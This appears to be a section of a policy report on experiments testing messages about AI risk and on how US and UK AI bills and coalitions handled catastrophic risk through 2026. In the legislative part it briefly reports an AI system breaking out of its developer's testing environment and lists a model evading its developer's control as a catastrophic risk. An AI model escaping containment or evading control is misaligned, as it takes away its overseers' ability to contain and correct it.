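Campaigning may not fully explain the high levels of concern in 2026. Landymore credited AI leaders, writing that most Americans were accepting their warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. 商傳媒's report on the Ipsos poll mentioned malfunctioning AI agents, break-ins to company computer systems, researchers' warnings and data centres' electricity use.

Campaigns, news coverage or people's own experience with AI could have changed their minds. The AP-NORC, Quinnipiac and Ipsos results all came out within a month of Amodei's call for a slowdown on 12 September, when the subject was in the news and AI had been improving for years. Someone who told Ipsos that she feared losing control of AI may have watched one of ControlAI's videos, heard Amodei on the radio, or seen an agent delete her files at work. Asking people in a poll what changed their minds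 would not settle the question, because people are often wrong about this.

The polls also don't show that extinction warnings failed. AI ranks below the economy, but it might have ranked lower still without the warnings. To find out what a message does, researchers have to choose at random who sees it and who doesn't.

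## Experiments that compare messages about AI risk

Which message an experiment favors can depend on what it measures. Suppose someone reads two leaflets, one about AI taking jobs and one about AI killing everyone. He says the jobs leaflet is better but worries more about the extinction leaflet, and a week later he has signed neither petition. A researcher who asked which leaflet he preferred would recommend the jobs leaflet, a researcher who measured his concern would recommend the extinction leaflet, and a researcher who counted signatures would recommend rewriting both.

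Tests of preference or concern do not measure action, though campaigners often quote them as if they did. In Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments, reading about extinction made AI seem slightly more dangerous, but participants had no petition to sign. A campaign that wants laws needs people to act, so the most useful experiments give participants a chance to act.

### Choosing the best and worst of four messages

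On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They wanted to know which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

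They used maximum difference scaling, a technique from market research. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and the least compelling. Each respondent saw each message about three times. An advantage of this method over ratings is that respondents have to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one by one often give nearly all of them high marks.

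Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once. A simple score for each message is the number of people who picked it as best minus the number who picked it as worst. The figures in this table are invented.

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| Children | 30 | 15 | +15 |
| Weapons | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −35 |

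The scores always add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst. Some messages must therefore score below zero even if all of them work. The table could show the same scores if the jobs message got 31 people in 100 to sign a petition and the extinction message got 30, or if neither message got anyone to sign. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to show each message to a separate group, show another group nothing, and count the signatures.

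A message with a low score can still work very well on a few people. In the example, extinction came last, with ten people finding it the most compelling message. If those ten would join a march, while the 40 who chose jobs would do no more than agree, a protest group should use the extinction message.

Finally, respondents compared messages side by side, but voters usually see one at a time. Hsee's experiment with broken dishes showed that people can reverse their judgement when they see options together rather than separately. A voter may take a message about extinction seriously on its own but find it remote next to a message about her job.

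### What Americans picked

Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last.

Each theme had only three messages, so one unpopular message could greatly lower a theme's average. In the mental health theme, people strongly disliked "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero, because people picked the other two as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

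The subject of a message seems to have mattered more than its style. Trippenbach and colleagues varied their approach within each theme. They described a risk in some messages, and in others they appealed to consensus, reported what other people were doing or told a story. Jobs and children did better than the other themes whatever the approach. But three sentences are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, so bad writing might also explain why extinction did worse. Trippenbach and colleagues list the small number of messages as a limitation.

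The result for weapons, like the success of *The Day After*, fits poorly with Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people reject warnings about death. They suspected that current worries about global security had raised the score.

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Inequality did best among those aged 25 to 34, and weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People over 65 with adult children responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children, although many of them must have retired.

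Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead to much political action. People in focus groups rarely connected their own jobs with politics, so a respondent could pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then sign up for a training course instead of writing to Congress.

### Social Change Lab's score of 14

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that came closer to measuring action. Its funding request on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, describes a plan to divide participants into eight groups and compare how messages about harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and extinction affected what people intended to do. The researchers would also give participants something real to do, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

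The lab ran the trial on 3,467 British adults and published it in March 2026. It assigned people at random and registered its plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

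Whether a score of 14 out of 100 means that a message hardly works depends on how the lab built the index, which the post does not explain. Since the top score is exactly 100, the lab probably scaled the other harms against the most effective one, perhaps by expressing each effect as a share of the largest. In that case, if reading about the environment made 10% more people willing to act, a score of 14 would mean that reading about extinction made only 1.4% more willing, an effect so small that a campaigner should drop the message.

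Another common way to compare messages is to take several measures, score the best harm on each as 100 and the worst as zero, and then average the scores. Suppose 28% of people who read about the environment signed a petition, 26% of those who read about extinction did, and the groups who read about other harms fell in between. Environment would get 100 and extinction zero, although the difference was only two percentage points. If extinction came last on most measures and slightly higher on one or two, it could easily average 14. The scores therefore show that extinction came last, but not that it had little effect.

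Signature counts for each group would help to settle this, but the post reports only that more than a quarter of all participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. Readers can infer very little about any one group from that total. With eight equal groups, for example, the total would be 26% if every group signed at that rate, or if nobody who read about extinction signed and the other seven groups signed at just under 30%. With about 430 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about six percentage points, so the trial could detect a large gap in signing but would probably miss a small one.

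The petition was also for AI regulation in general. Someone who had just read about data centres using up water could sign it hoping for stricter planning rules. Even if the environment group signed the most, that would not show that its members wanted any law on superintelligence.

The post reports three things that moved people from concern to action: anger, harm that is happening now, and concern for others. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. But the lab randomized which harms people read about, not how angry they felt, so people who anger easily may just be more likely to sign petitions anyway. If anger does cause action, campaigners could also try an angrier message about extinction. A message about companies gambling with other people's lives might work better than one about a distant catastrophe that is nobody's fault.

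The founder sees the same pattern outside the trial. PauseAI's London march drew 300 people, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. Signing a petition takes much less effort than marching through London in February, so the superintelligence statement of October 2025 is a fairer comparison. It has more than 134,000 signatures, though people anywhere in the world could sign it. The Pennsylvania petition also had the great advantage that its signatories could win, which the index doesn't measure.

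The post alone is not a sufficient source on the trial. It argues against opening with extinction, and it misreports another source by attributing to Trippenbach and colleagues a third psychological barrier, about stories needing a hero and a victim, that is not in their paper. But extinction came last both in the post's scores and in the American test. The tests disagree less about the winner than they seem to, because the American test did not include environmental harm as a theme.

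The post also notes that job loss comes up first in many surveys of what people fear, yet scored only 58 on the index. People can worry most about one harm but act on another, so a campaigner who picks her opening from an opinion poll may choose wrongly.

### A speech about jobs

A representative experiment had already tested messages about jobs when the founder wrote that none had tested what mobilises Americans on AI. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024, of whom 3,979 were in the United States, 3,701 in Germany and 3,738 in Italy.

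Most participants read a short speech by a fictional politician about automation and AI. The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech said the future was uncertain and promised both to keep the country at the cutting edge and to protect workers. A control group read no speech. Those who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue.

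The researchers then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether people would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the speeches. They had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that nobody would worry about being identified. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points.

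| Speech | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses in their reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation, is true only of the optimistic and balanced speeches, which made people less willing to sign. The pessimistic speech, the kind a campaigner would give, made no clear difference to their willingness to sign, even though it persuaded many listeners that politicians should do something.

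Battiston and colleagues found the same result among the 8,846 participants who paid attention, as judged by their making few mistakes on the questions about the text. In this group, the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced willingness to sign by more than six points, and the pessimistic speech still had no significant effect.

The pessimistic speech did raise willingness to sign in two groups, by nearly seven points among people over 65 and by about five points among people who were not in work, education or training, many of whom must have been retired. The researchers examined more than a dozen groups, so one or two could stand out by chance, but older people also responded strongly to the message about jobs in the American message test. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren. The speeches did not make listeners think they were more likely to lose their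 own jobs, which also suggests that they were worrying about others.

The pessimistic speech did not mobilise more people, possibly because it ended with a politician promising to protect workers. A listener who believes that someone in power is already dealing with a problem has less reason to sign anything. Campaigners normally say the opposite, that politicians will do nothing unless people demand it, but Battiston and colleagues didn't test that message.

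About 43% of participants said they were willing to sign a petition, but only 320 people, or about 3%, signed on the website. The gap was partly due to the polling company allowing the link only at the end of the survey, when people had already finished their task. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

The researchers could count how many people in each group clicked on the link, but not how many went on to sign, so the experiment cannot show whether the pessimistic speech produced more signatures than no speech did. The table shows effects on what people said they would do. Only one in 15 followed through, so a speech that made people slightly more determined could matter more than one that made more of them say yes.

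When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the speech they had read no longer affected which policies they wanted. In the meantime, Donald Trump had been elected and the German government had fallen, and both events gave people other things to think about. A campaign would normally repeat its message many times, which might make the effect last longer.

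None of the speeches mentioned extinction, so the experiment does not show that opening with extinction works better than opening with jobs. It does weaken the assumption that, because people worry about jobs, talking about jobs will get them to protest.

### An hour at Harvard

A single sentence in a survey may also be too short for a warning about extinction. Most people know what it means to lose a job, but many have never heard why a computer program would kill anyone. On 11 March 2026, an audience at Harvard spent about an hour hearing the reasons. Soares presented the argument of his book for 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments, and then took questions from the audience for 13 minutes.

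In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared survey answers from before and after an event that about 180 people attended. The survey asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies could develop it largely without interference. Among the 89 people who completed the survey both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

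The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so a few people moving up a range were enough to shift the median that much. The average rose only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

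The effect depended heavily on what people already knew. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject before.

| Had heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| At expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

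Newcomers moved the most. Nine of the 15 (60%) became more worried, and none became less worried. This is encouraging for MIRI, since most voters are also newcomers. But nine people is a small number, and they had chosen to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before it began, 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters in a July 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. A talk to 89 randomly chosen undergraduates might have had very different results.

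The study also had no comparison group. Listeners may have felt they ought to give a higher number after an hour with a persuasive speaker, even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. The paper acknowledges the risk of social pressure, the self-selected audience and the limits of studying a single event.

The event measured belief and concern but not action. Agreement with the 2023 sentence rose only from 93% to 96% because it had little room to rise. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The audience had no petition to sign, and nobody recorded whether they later wrote to Congress.

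Even so, the event may help to explain why extinction does badly in message tests while ControlAI persuades so many of the politicians it meets. A 45-minute briefing in Parliament, like the evening at Harvard, gives the listener time to object and hear a reply, while the message tests gave respondents one sentence. If extinction needs a long explanation, it could work well in a meeting with a legislator but poorly in a leaflet. A fair test would also need an hour-long talk on job loss, because a long talk by a good speaker might make people more worried about almost anything.

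### Messages about what to do

Most of these experiments compared dangers, but campaigners also have to say what they want done about them, and their choice of demand may matter as much. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) combined a survey and focus groups in Britain with tests of five messages about policy. According to the web version of the report, Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the public already has strong views about AI that are largely protective and similar across groups. A former teacher in Lancashire said of AI, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us."

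If most people already favour regulation, a new message can't increase support by much. It could still make people care more about the issue or give them a specific law to ask for. Tests that measure only agreement would miss both effects.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these experiments tested whether a warning about extinction alone builds more support for a law against catastrophic risk than the same warning plus other risks. That comparison matters most to the dispute over messages.

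A good experiment would give each position in the dispute a text of its own.

| What people read | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Extinction only | MIRI's advice to say the most important thing plainly |
| Extinction, then jobs, children and AI-enabled coups | Whether naming every serious risk weakens the warning |
| Jobs and children, then extinction | Sherman's "side roads" |
| Jobs and children only | Whether anger about familiar harms spreads to laws on catastrophic risk |
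| An article about something else | What people would have said anyway |

All the texts about AI should take about a minute to read, because a campaigner who adds a danger has less time for the others. But if the text covering many risks did worse, researchers would not know whether the extra risks had weakened the warning or whether the text had explained extinction too briefly. They could find out by adding a longer text that spends a full minute on extinction and then covers the other risks.

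The results also depend on which laws researchers ask about. They could ask about one law that requires companies to get permission before training the most powerful systems, and another that requires chatbots to check their users' ages. A message that raised support for both equally would have made people more supportive of regulation in general, while one that raised support only for age checks would have built a movement for something other than preventing extinction. Respondents should also have to choose which law their representative should spend time on, since hardly anyone objects to a law when they don't have to give up anything to support it.

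If about a quarter of people sign a petition anyway, researchers would need roughly 3,500 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of three percentage points, or about 17,500 people for the five texts in the table. Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants, according to Manifund, or some $8 each. At that price, recruitment for the experiment would cost about $145,000.

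Petition signatures would be a reasonable measure of action if researchers recorded which text each signatory had read. Letters to a representative would be a better measure. A month after the experiment, researchers could invite every participant to write one about AI in their own words, and count how many letters mentioned losing control of AI.

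## Catastrophic risk in AI bills and the coalitions behind them

Comparing AI bills tests messages less cleanly than an experiment would, because two bills never differ only in how campaigners described them. One may impose heavier duties, face richer opponents or come to a vote just after an AI system has frightened people. But unlike surveys, bills can show what legislators keep when they bargain.

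### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, which both addressed catastrophic risks from AI. The youth organisation Encode co-sponsored both bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

Wiener argued that the largest AI companies had already promised to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, and that SB 1047 would hold them to that promise. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate such risks instead, and other opponents feared that developers would stop releasing open models if they could be liable for how others used them. *How the U.S. One Big Beautiful Bill Will Shape AI Regulation* welcomed the veto of SB 1047 and dismissed a similar New York bill as guarding against "theoretical" harms.

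In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models when a small specialised one might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended making companies more transparent, and SB 53 largely followed it. The table compares the texts of the two bills.

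| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of developers | Take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut a model down completely | No such duty |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
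| Cloud companies | Check customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | No such duty |

SB 53 still addressed catastrophic risk but no longer imposed a duty to prevent it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, approved of the law's light requirements but pointed out that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with them by publishing a bare, general document, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one.

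The lighter duties in SB 53 explain the different outcome better than any change of message, since Wiener talked about catastrophic risk both times. In 2025 he also had the support of the governor's experts and Anthropic. SB 53's success supports the view of Soares's friend that a slightly milder SB 1047 might have survived, though Soares would surely consider SB 53 far too weak.

Child-safety bills in California fared much the same. In October 2025 Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. On the same day he vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many such chatbots away from children. Few messages are more popular than protecting children, but he rejected the bill because he thought it went too far.

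SB 1047 also failed despite having allies. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had endorsed it. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom signed two laws that the union wanted on digital copies of performers. Leicht would have predicted that the actors would get their protections while the people worried about catastrophe got nothing, but these were separate bills, and nobody is known to have traded one for another.

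### The ban that 99 senators rejected

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. SB 53 was still before the California legislature, so the ban could have made it unenforceable before it reached Governor Newsom. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to federal grants, so states that wanted the money would have had to stop regulating AI.

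State officials gave the opposition to the moratorium on state AI enforcement its influence among Republicans. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* counted 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors against the moratorium, along with legislators from all 50 states. Campaigners warned that a state that regulated AI could lose its share of the full $42 billion broadband fund, not just of the $500 million set aside for AI, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

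Child-safety groups made much of the moral case against the ban on state AI regulation. WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states* reported that parents whose children had died as a result of online harms asked senators to remove it. Artists mattered because Senator Marsha Blackburn represents Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a law against copying a performer's voice with AI. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* describes the role of the Human Artistry Campaign, which speaks for recording artists and songwriters.

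AI safety groups did much of the organising but said little about extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, publicised a letter from 260 state lawmakers, 130 of them Republicans and 129 Democrats. MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* announced that ARI had also helped to collect 25,000 petitions in two weeks. Encode and ARI signed a letter with Common Sense Media and others that asked senators to protect families, children and creators. In a second letter, Encode and others wrote about eating disorders, scams aimed at the elderly and deepfakes. Encode had spent the previous year supporting a bill about mass casualties, but the reason it gave in *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, published by Senate Commerce Committee Democrats, was deepfake pornography and fraud.

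These groups could work together because the ban covered nearly every state AI law. A parent who wanted to keep a chatbot law and a researcher who wanted to keep SB 53 both needed lawmakers to vote against the ban.

Cruz almost split the coalition against the ban on state AI laws. On 29 June he and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety, deceptive practices and people's likenesses, according to Engadget's *Senate votes against curbing state-level AI regulation*. Laws on catastrophic risk were not exempt. If the children's groups and artists had accepted, they would have got what they wanted, and SB 53 would have lost its most powerful defenders.

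They refused because a state law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Campaigners told Blackburn that Tennessee's laws might fail that test. She withdrew, saying the wording was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". On 1 July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Senators' support for state laws was weaker than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted with the majority once he had lost.

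Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* noted that he left out the many Republican officials who had also objected. The campaign against the ban was about harms other than extinction, but it preserved the states' power to legislate on catastrophic risk. No one can say how the vote would have gone if the campaign had been about extinction. The power's survival also depended on the bad drafting of the ban's exemption, since a clearer one might have satisfied Blackburn.

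### How the White House treated child safety

Supporters of pre-emption, a federal ban on state AI laws, seem to have learned from this defeat. Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*) and failed again. On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told his advisers to draft pre-emption legislation for Congress. The signed order, unlike the leaked draft, promised that this legislation would leave child-safety laws alone (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said at the signing, "kids safety, we're going to protect", but the order made no such promise about catastrophic risk.

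In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its proposals for AI legislation. Sacks summed them up as five Cs, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* observed that frontier risks were not a major focus, and suggested that the administration may have put children first to make pre-emption easier to accept.

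Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*, reports that by June the White House was openly offering to support three laws on children's online safety, age checks and digital likenesses if Congress blocked state AI regulation for three years. Blackburn led the work on the text. This is an awkward precedent for people who begin with harm to children and hope to reach frontier AI later, because the government offered support for child safety in exchange for a halt to state rules on other AI issues.

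### The catastrophic-risk bill that left the rest behind

Events in 2026 then gave arguments about catastrophic risk more influence in Washington. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Bullock wrote that officials who had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI began to talk about balancing innovation with safety, and even about licensing models before release. In June the government's use of export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw a related model from the public.

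That month two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had looked for a Democratic partner for months, and Trahan said she joined because of Mythos. The draft would have made the largest developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to audits by licensed outside bodies. In return, it would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years. Its 45 sections also covered schools, research and the labour market.

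The 2025 coalition largely held together against the draft bill. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that the leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft traded away child-safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety group, liked the audits but wanted states to lead.

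Child-safety advocates had good reason to object. Bullock thought courts would probably apply the ban to any state law that companies could obey only by changing how they trained a model, which might include many laws on children's chatbots. He argued that it made no political sense for the bill to block laws with such powerful supporters while offering those supporters nothing. He expected most of the AI safety community, and perhaps child-safety advocates, to stop opposing the bill if it replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

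In July, Obernolte and Trahan took the frontier provisions out of the larger draft and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act. Leicht had predicted that legislators would drop catastrophic risk from a broad package, but these two kept it and dropped nearly everything else.

The act defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the possible causes include a model evading its developer's control. If the danger is imminent, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This goes well beyond SB 53, and in some ways beyond SB 1047.

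In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill's sponsors Obernolte and Trahan both promised to protect the public from catastrophic risk. Erin Houchin, a Republican, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. None of them mentioned extinction. Mythos and the escape seem to have done more than any campaign to bring Republicans to this position, though earlier warnings may have helped legislators see what such events could lead to.

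In exchange, the act would again pre-empt some state laws, barring states from placing new duties on developers for independent audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. It would preserve state laws that protect minors. The table shows how each proposal would have treated these two kinds of state law.

| Proposal | State child-safety laws | State laws on catastrophic risk |
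|---|---|---|
| Cruz and Blackburn's compromise, June 2025 | Exempt, with a loophole | Frozen for five years in states that took the money |
| Legislation ordered by Trump, December 2025 | Exempt | Not exempt |
| White House offer, June 2026 | Federal laws on children's online safety in exchange for a three-year block on state AI laws | Blocked for three years, with nothing in exchange |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Some probably blocked for three years | Blocked for three years, with federal rules instead |
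| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Kept | New duties barred for good, with federal rules instead |

Politicians have usually tried to keep state child-safety laws and to remove or replace state laws on catastrophic risk. This is partly because parents have political power. There is also a practical case for regulating catastrophic risk federally, since a model that could cause a catastrophe in one state could cause one in all of them, and the federal government has far more capacity to inspect it. Illinois now requires audits, but Bullock doubted that the state could run a complicated programme for companies based elsewhere. Under its law, the companies choose and pay their auditors, who may compete for business by being lenient.

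The exemption for children could also weaken the coalition, because it gives parents' groups much less reason to fight the FRONTIER Act than they had to fight Cruz's ban. That leaves AI safety groups with fewer allies in defending the state frontier laws, and those groups are divided over the act. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that states would lose their powers at once, while the new system of auditors would take years to set up. It also objected that the companies themselves would decide whether a dangerous model's benefits justified releasing it.

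The bill went to committee on 23 July and has not become law. No other attempt at pre-emption has become law either, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted on 29 November. Meanwhile, states have kept legislating. On 19 November, after Democrats won the House in the midterms, Trahan published a new outline that would let states keep any law that protected people better than the federal one. If that version passed, states could add to the federal rules on catastrophic risk as freely as to those on children. Congress would still have to decide who judges which law is more protective.

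### Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason, which described these provisions in November, argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

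Sanders reached this position by adding extinction to a case he was already making. He has long campaigned against the power of billionaires, and AI companies fit easily into that campaign. Transformer's article on the movement's need for "normies" reports that he met Soares and Yudkowsky at MIRI's offices in February 2026, a month before he proposed a bill to stop the building of data centres. At the press conference for that earlier bill, he listed the economy, democracy, privacy and emotional well-being before "even our very survival as human beings". In his account, a few very rich men are both taking people's jobs and risking their lives, so stopping them would address both problems.

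Each group in the coalition had its own reason to support the March bill's halt to construction. The September bill targets superintelligence itself, so it offers less to someone whose only complaint is electricity prices. But legislators could not achieve its aim by addressing those prices.

Some people on the left dislike the addition. Brian Merchant, who writes about technology and labour, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating among certain people on the labor left". Many of them think companies exaggerate how fast AI is improving, whereas people who fear extinction worry because it is improving so fast. Merchant also doubted that the head of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, could clearly state their goals for AI policy.

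The idea has drawn more support from the right than the bill has. Bannon and Beck signed the superintelligence statement of October 2025, but signing a one-sentence statement is a much smaller commitment than backing a new federal department proposed by a socialist. Josh Hawley, who has his own worries about advanced AI, has a separate bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, that would require developers to submit their systems to a federal evaluation programme.

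Sanders and Casar's bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it before the new session. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), but Trump will still have his veto. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the new Congress. It focuses on the part of the bill that matters most to people afraid of losing control of AI. Casar has not yet had to bargain over this ban with moderates, who may prefer Trahan's bill.

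### Money in the 2026 elections

Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign, but groups on several sides of the argument spent money on it. Federal records show who paid for an advertisement, how much it cost and which candidate it was meant to help or hurt, but they need not include its text. The tens of millions of dollars that Leading the Future reported raising therefore show how much the industry cares about AI law, but not whether it talked to voters about AI.

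The divisions are clearer in elections, where people who may need each other's votes on a superintelligence bill have tried to keep each other's candidates out of Congress. In a North Carolina primary in March, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam, while a political fund led by Brad Carson, the president of ARI, supported the sitting congresswoman, Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won. In San Francisco, Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's old seat against Saikat Chakrabarti, Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. A shared fear of AI did not outweigh their other disagreements or their different judgements about who could win.

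### Whether bills compete for time

California's record offers little evidence that bills on extinction and bills on present harms compete for legislators' time. Newsom signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, and in 2025 he signed SB 53 and the chatbot law within two weeks of each other. A full-time state legislature can evidently pass several AI laws in a year.

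Congress finds it much harder to pass anything, so its members attach AI measures to larger packages and trade them for each other. The measures do compete there, but more for a place in a deal than for hours of debate. The White House offer of June 2026 included three laws on online safety and likenesses and none on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act avoided this competition as a standalone bill, but it does not yet have a place on the calendar.

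The UK government controls most parliamentary time. In 2024 it promised binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, and two years later it had not passed them, despite the signatures ControlAI had collected. Lack of time may be part of the reason, but ministers also wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington, and might have delayed even with enough time.

### The Online Safety Act as a precedent

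Campaigners who cite Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 as a precedent trace it to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen a lot of material about suicide and self-harm on social media.

The history only partly fits this account. The government published its first proposals on internet safety in October 2017, a month before Molly died. By April 2019, soon after her father had made the case widely known, ministers were already proposing a single regime to cover terrorism, child abuse, disinformation and other harms. Her story gave the bill urgency and helped it survive several changes of prime minister, but the law was broad from an early stage and did not grow out of a rule about children. It narrowed in one important respect during its passage. In 2022 ministers removed the duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, while keeping and strengthening the protections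 for children.

In 2024 the regulator, Ofcom, explained that the act already covered some chatbots, and in February 2026 the government promised to extend it to the rest. The act is about what users see, so it can cover a chatbot that encourages self-harm but probably not a model that a company has never released.

No child-safety law in Britain or the United States appears to have been broadened to cover catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Some of these laws do affect how models are trained. Bullock notes that Texas forbids companies to develop a system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, and that some chatbot laws may be impossible to obey without changing how a model is trained. A draft bill by Blackburn comes closer to covering catastrophic risk because it combines child protection with a general duty of care on AI developers, but CSET expected intense industry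 resistance and Congress has not passed it.

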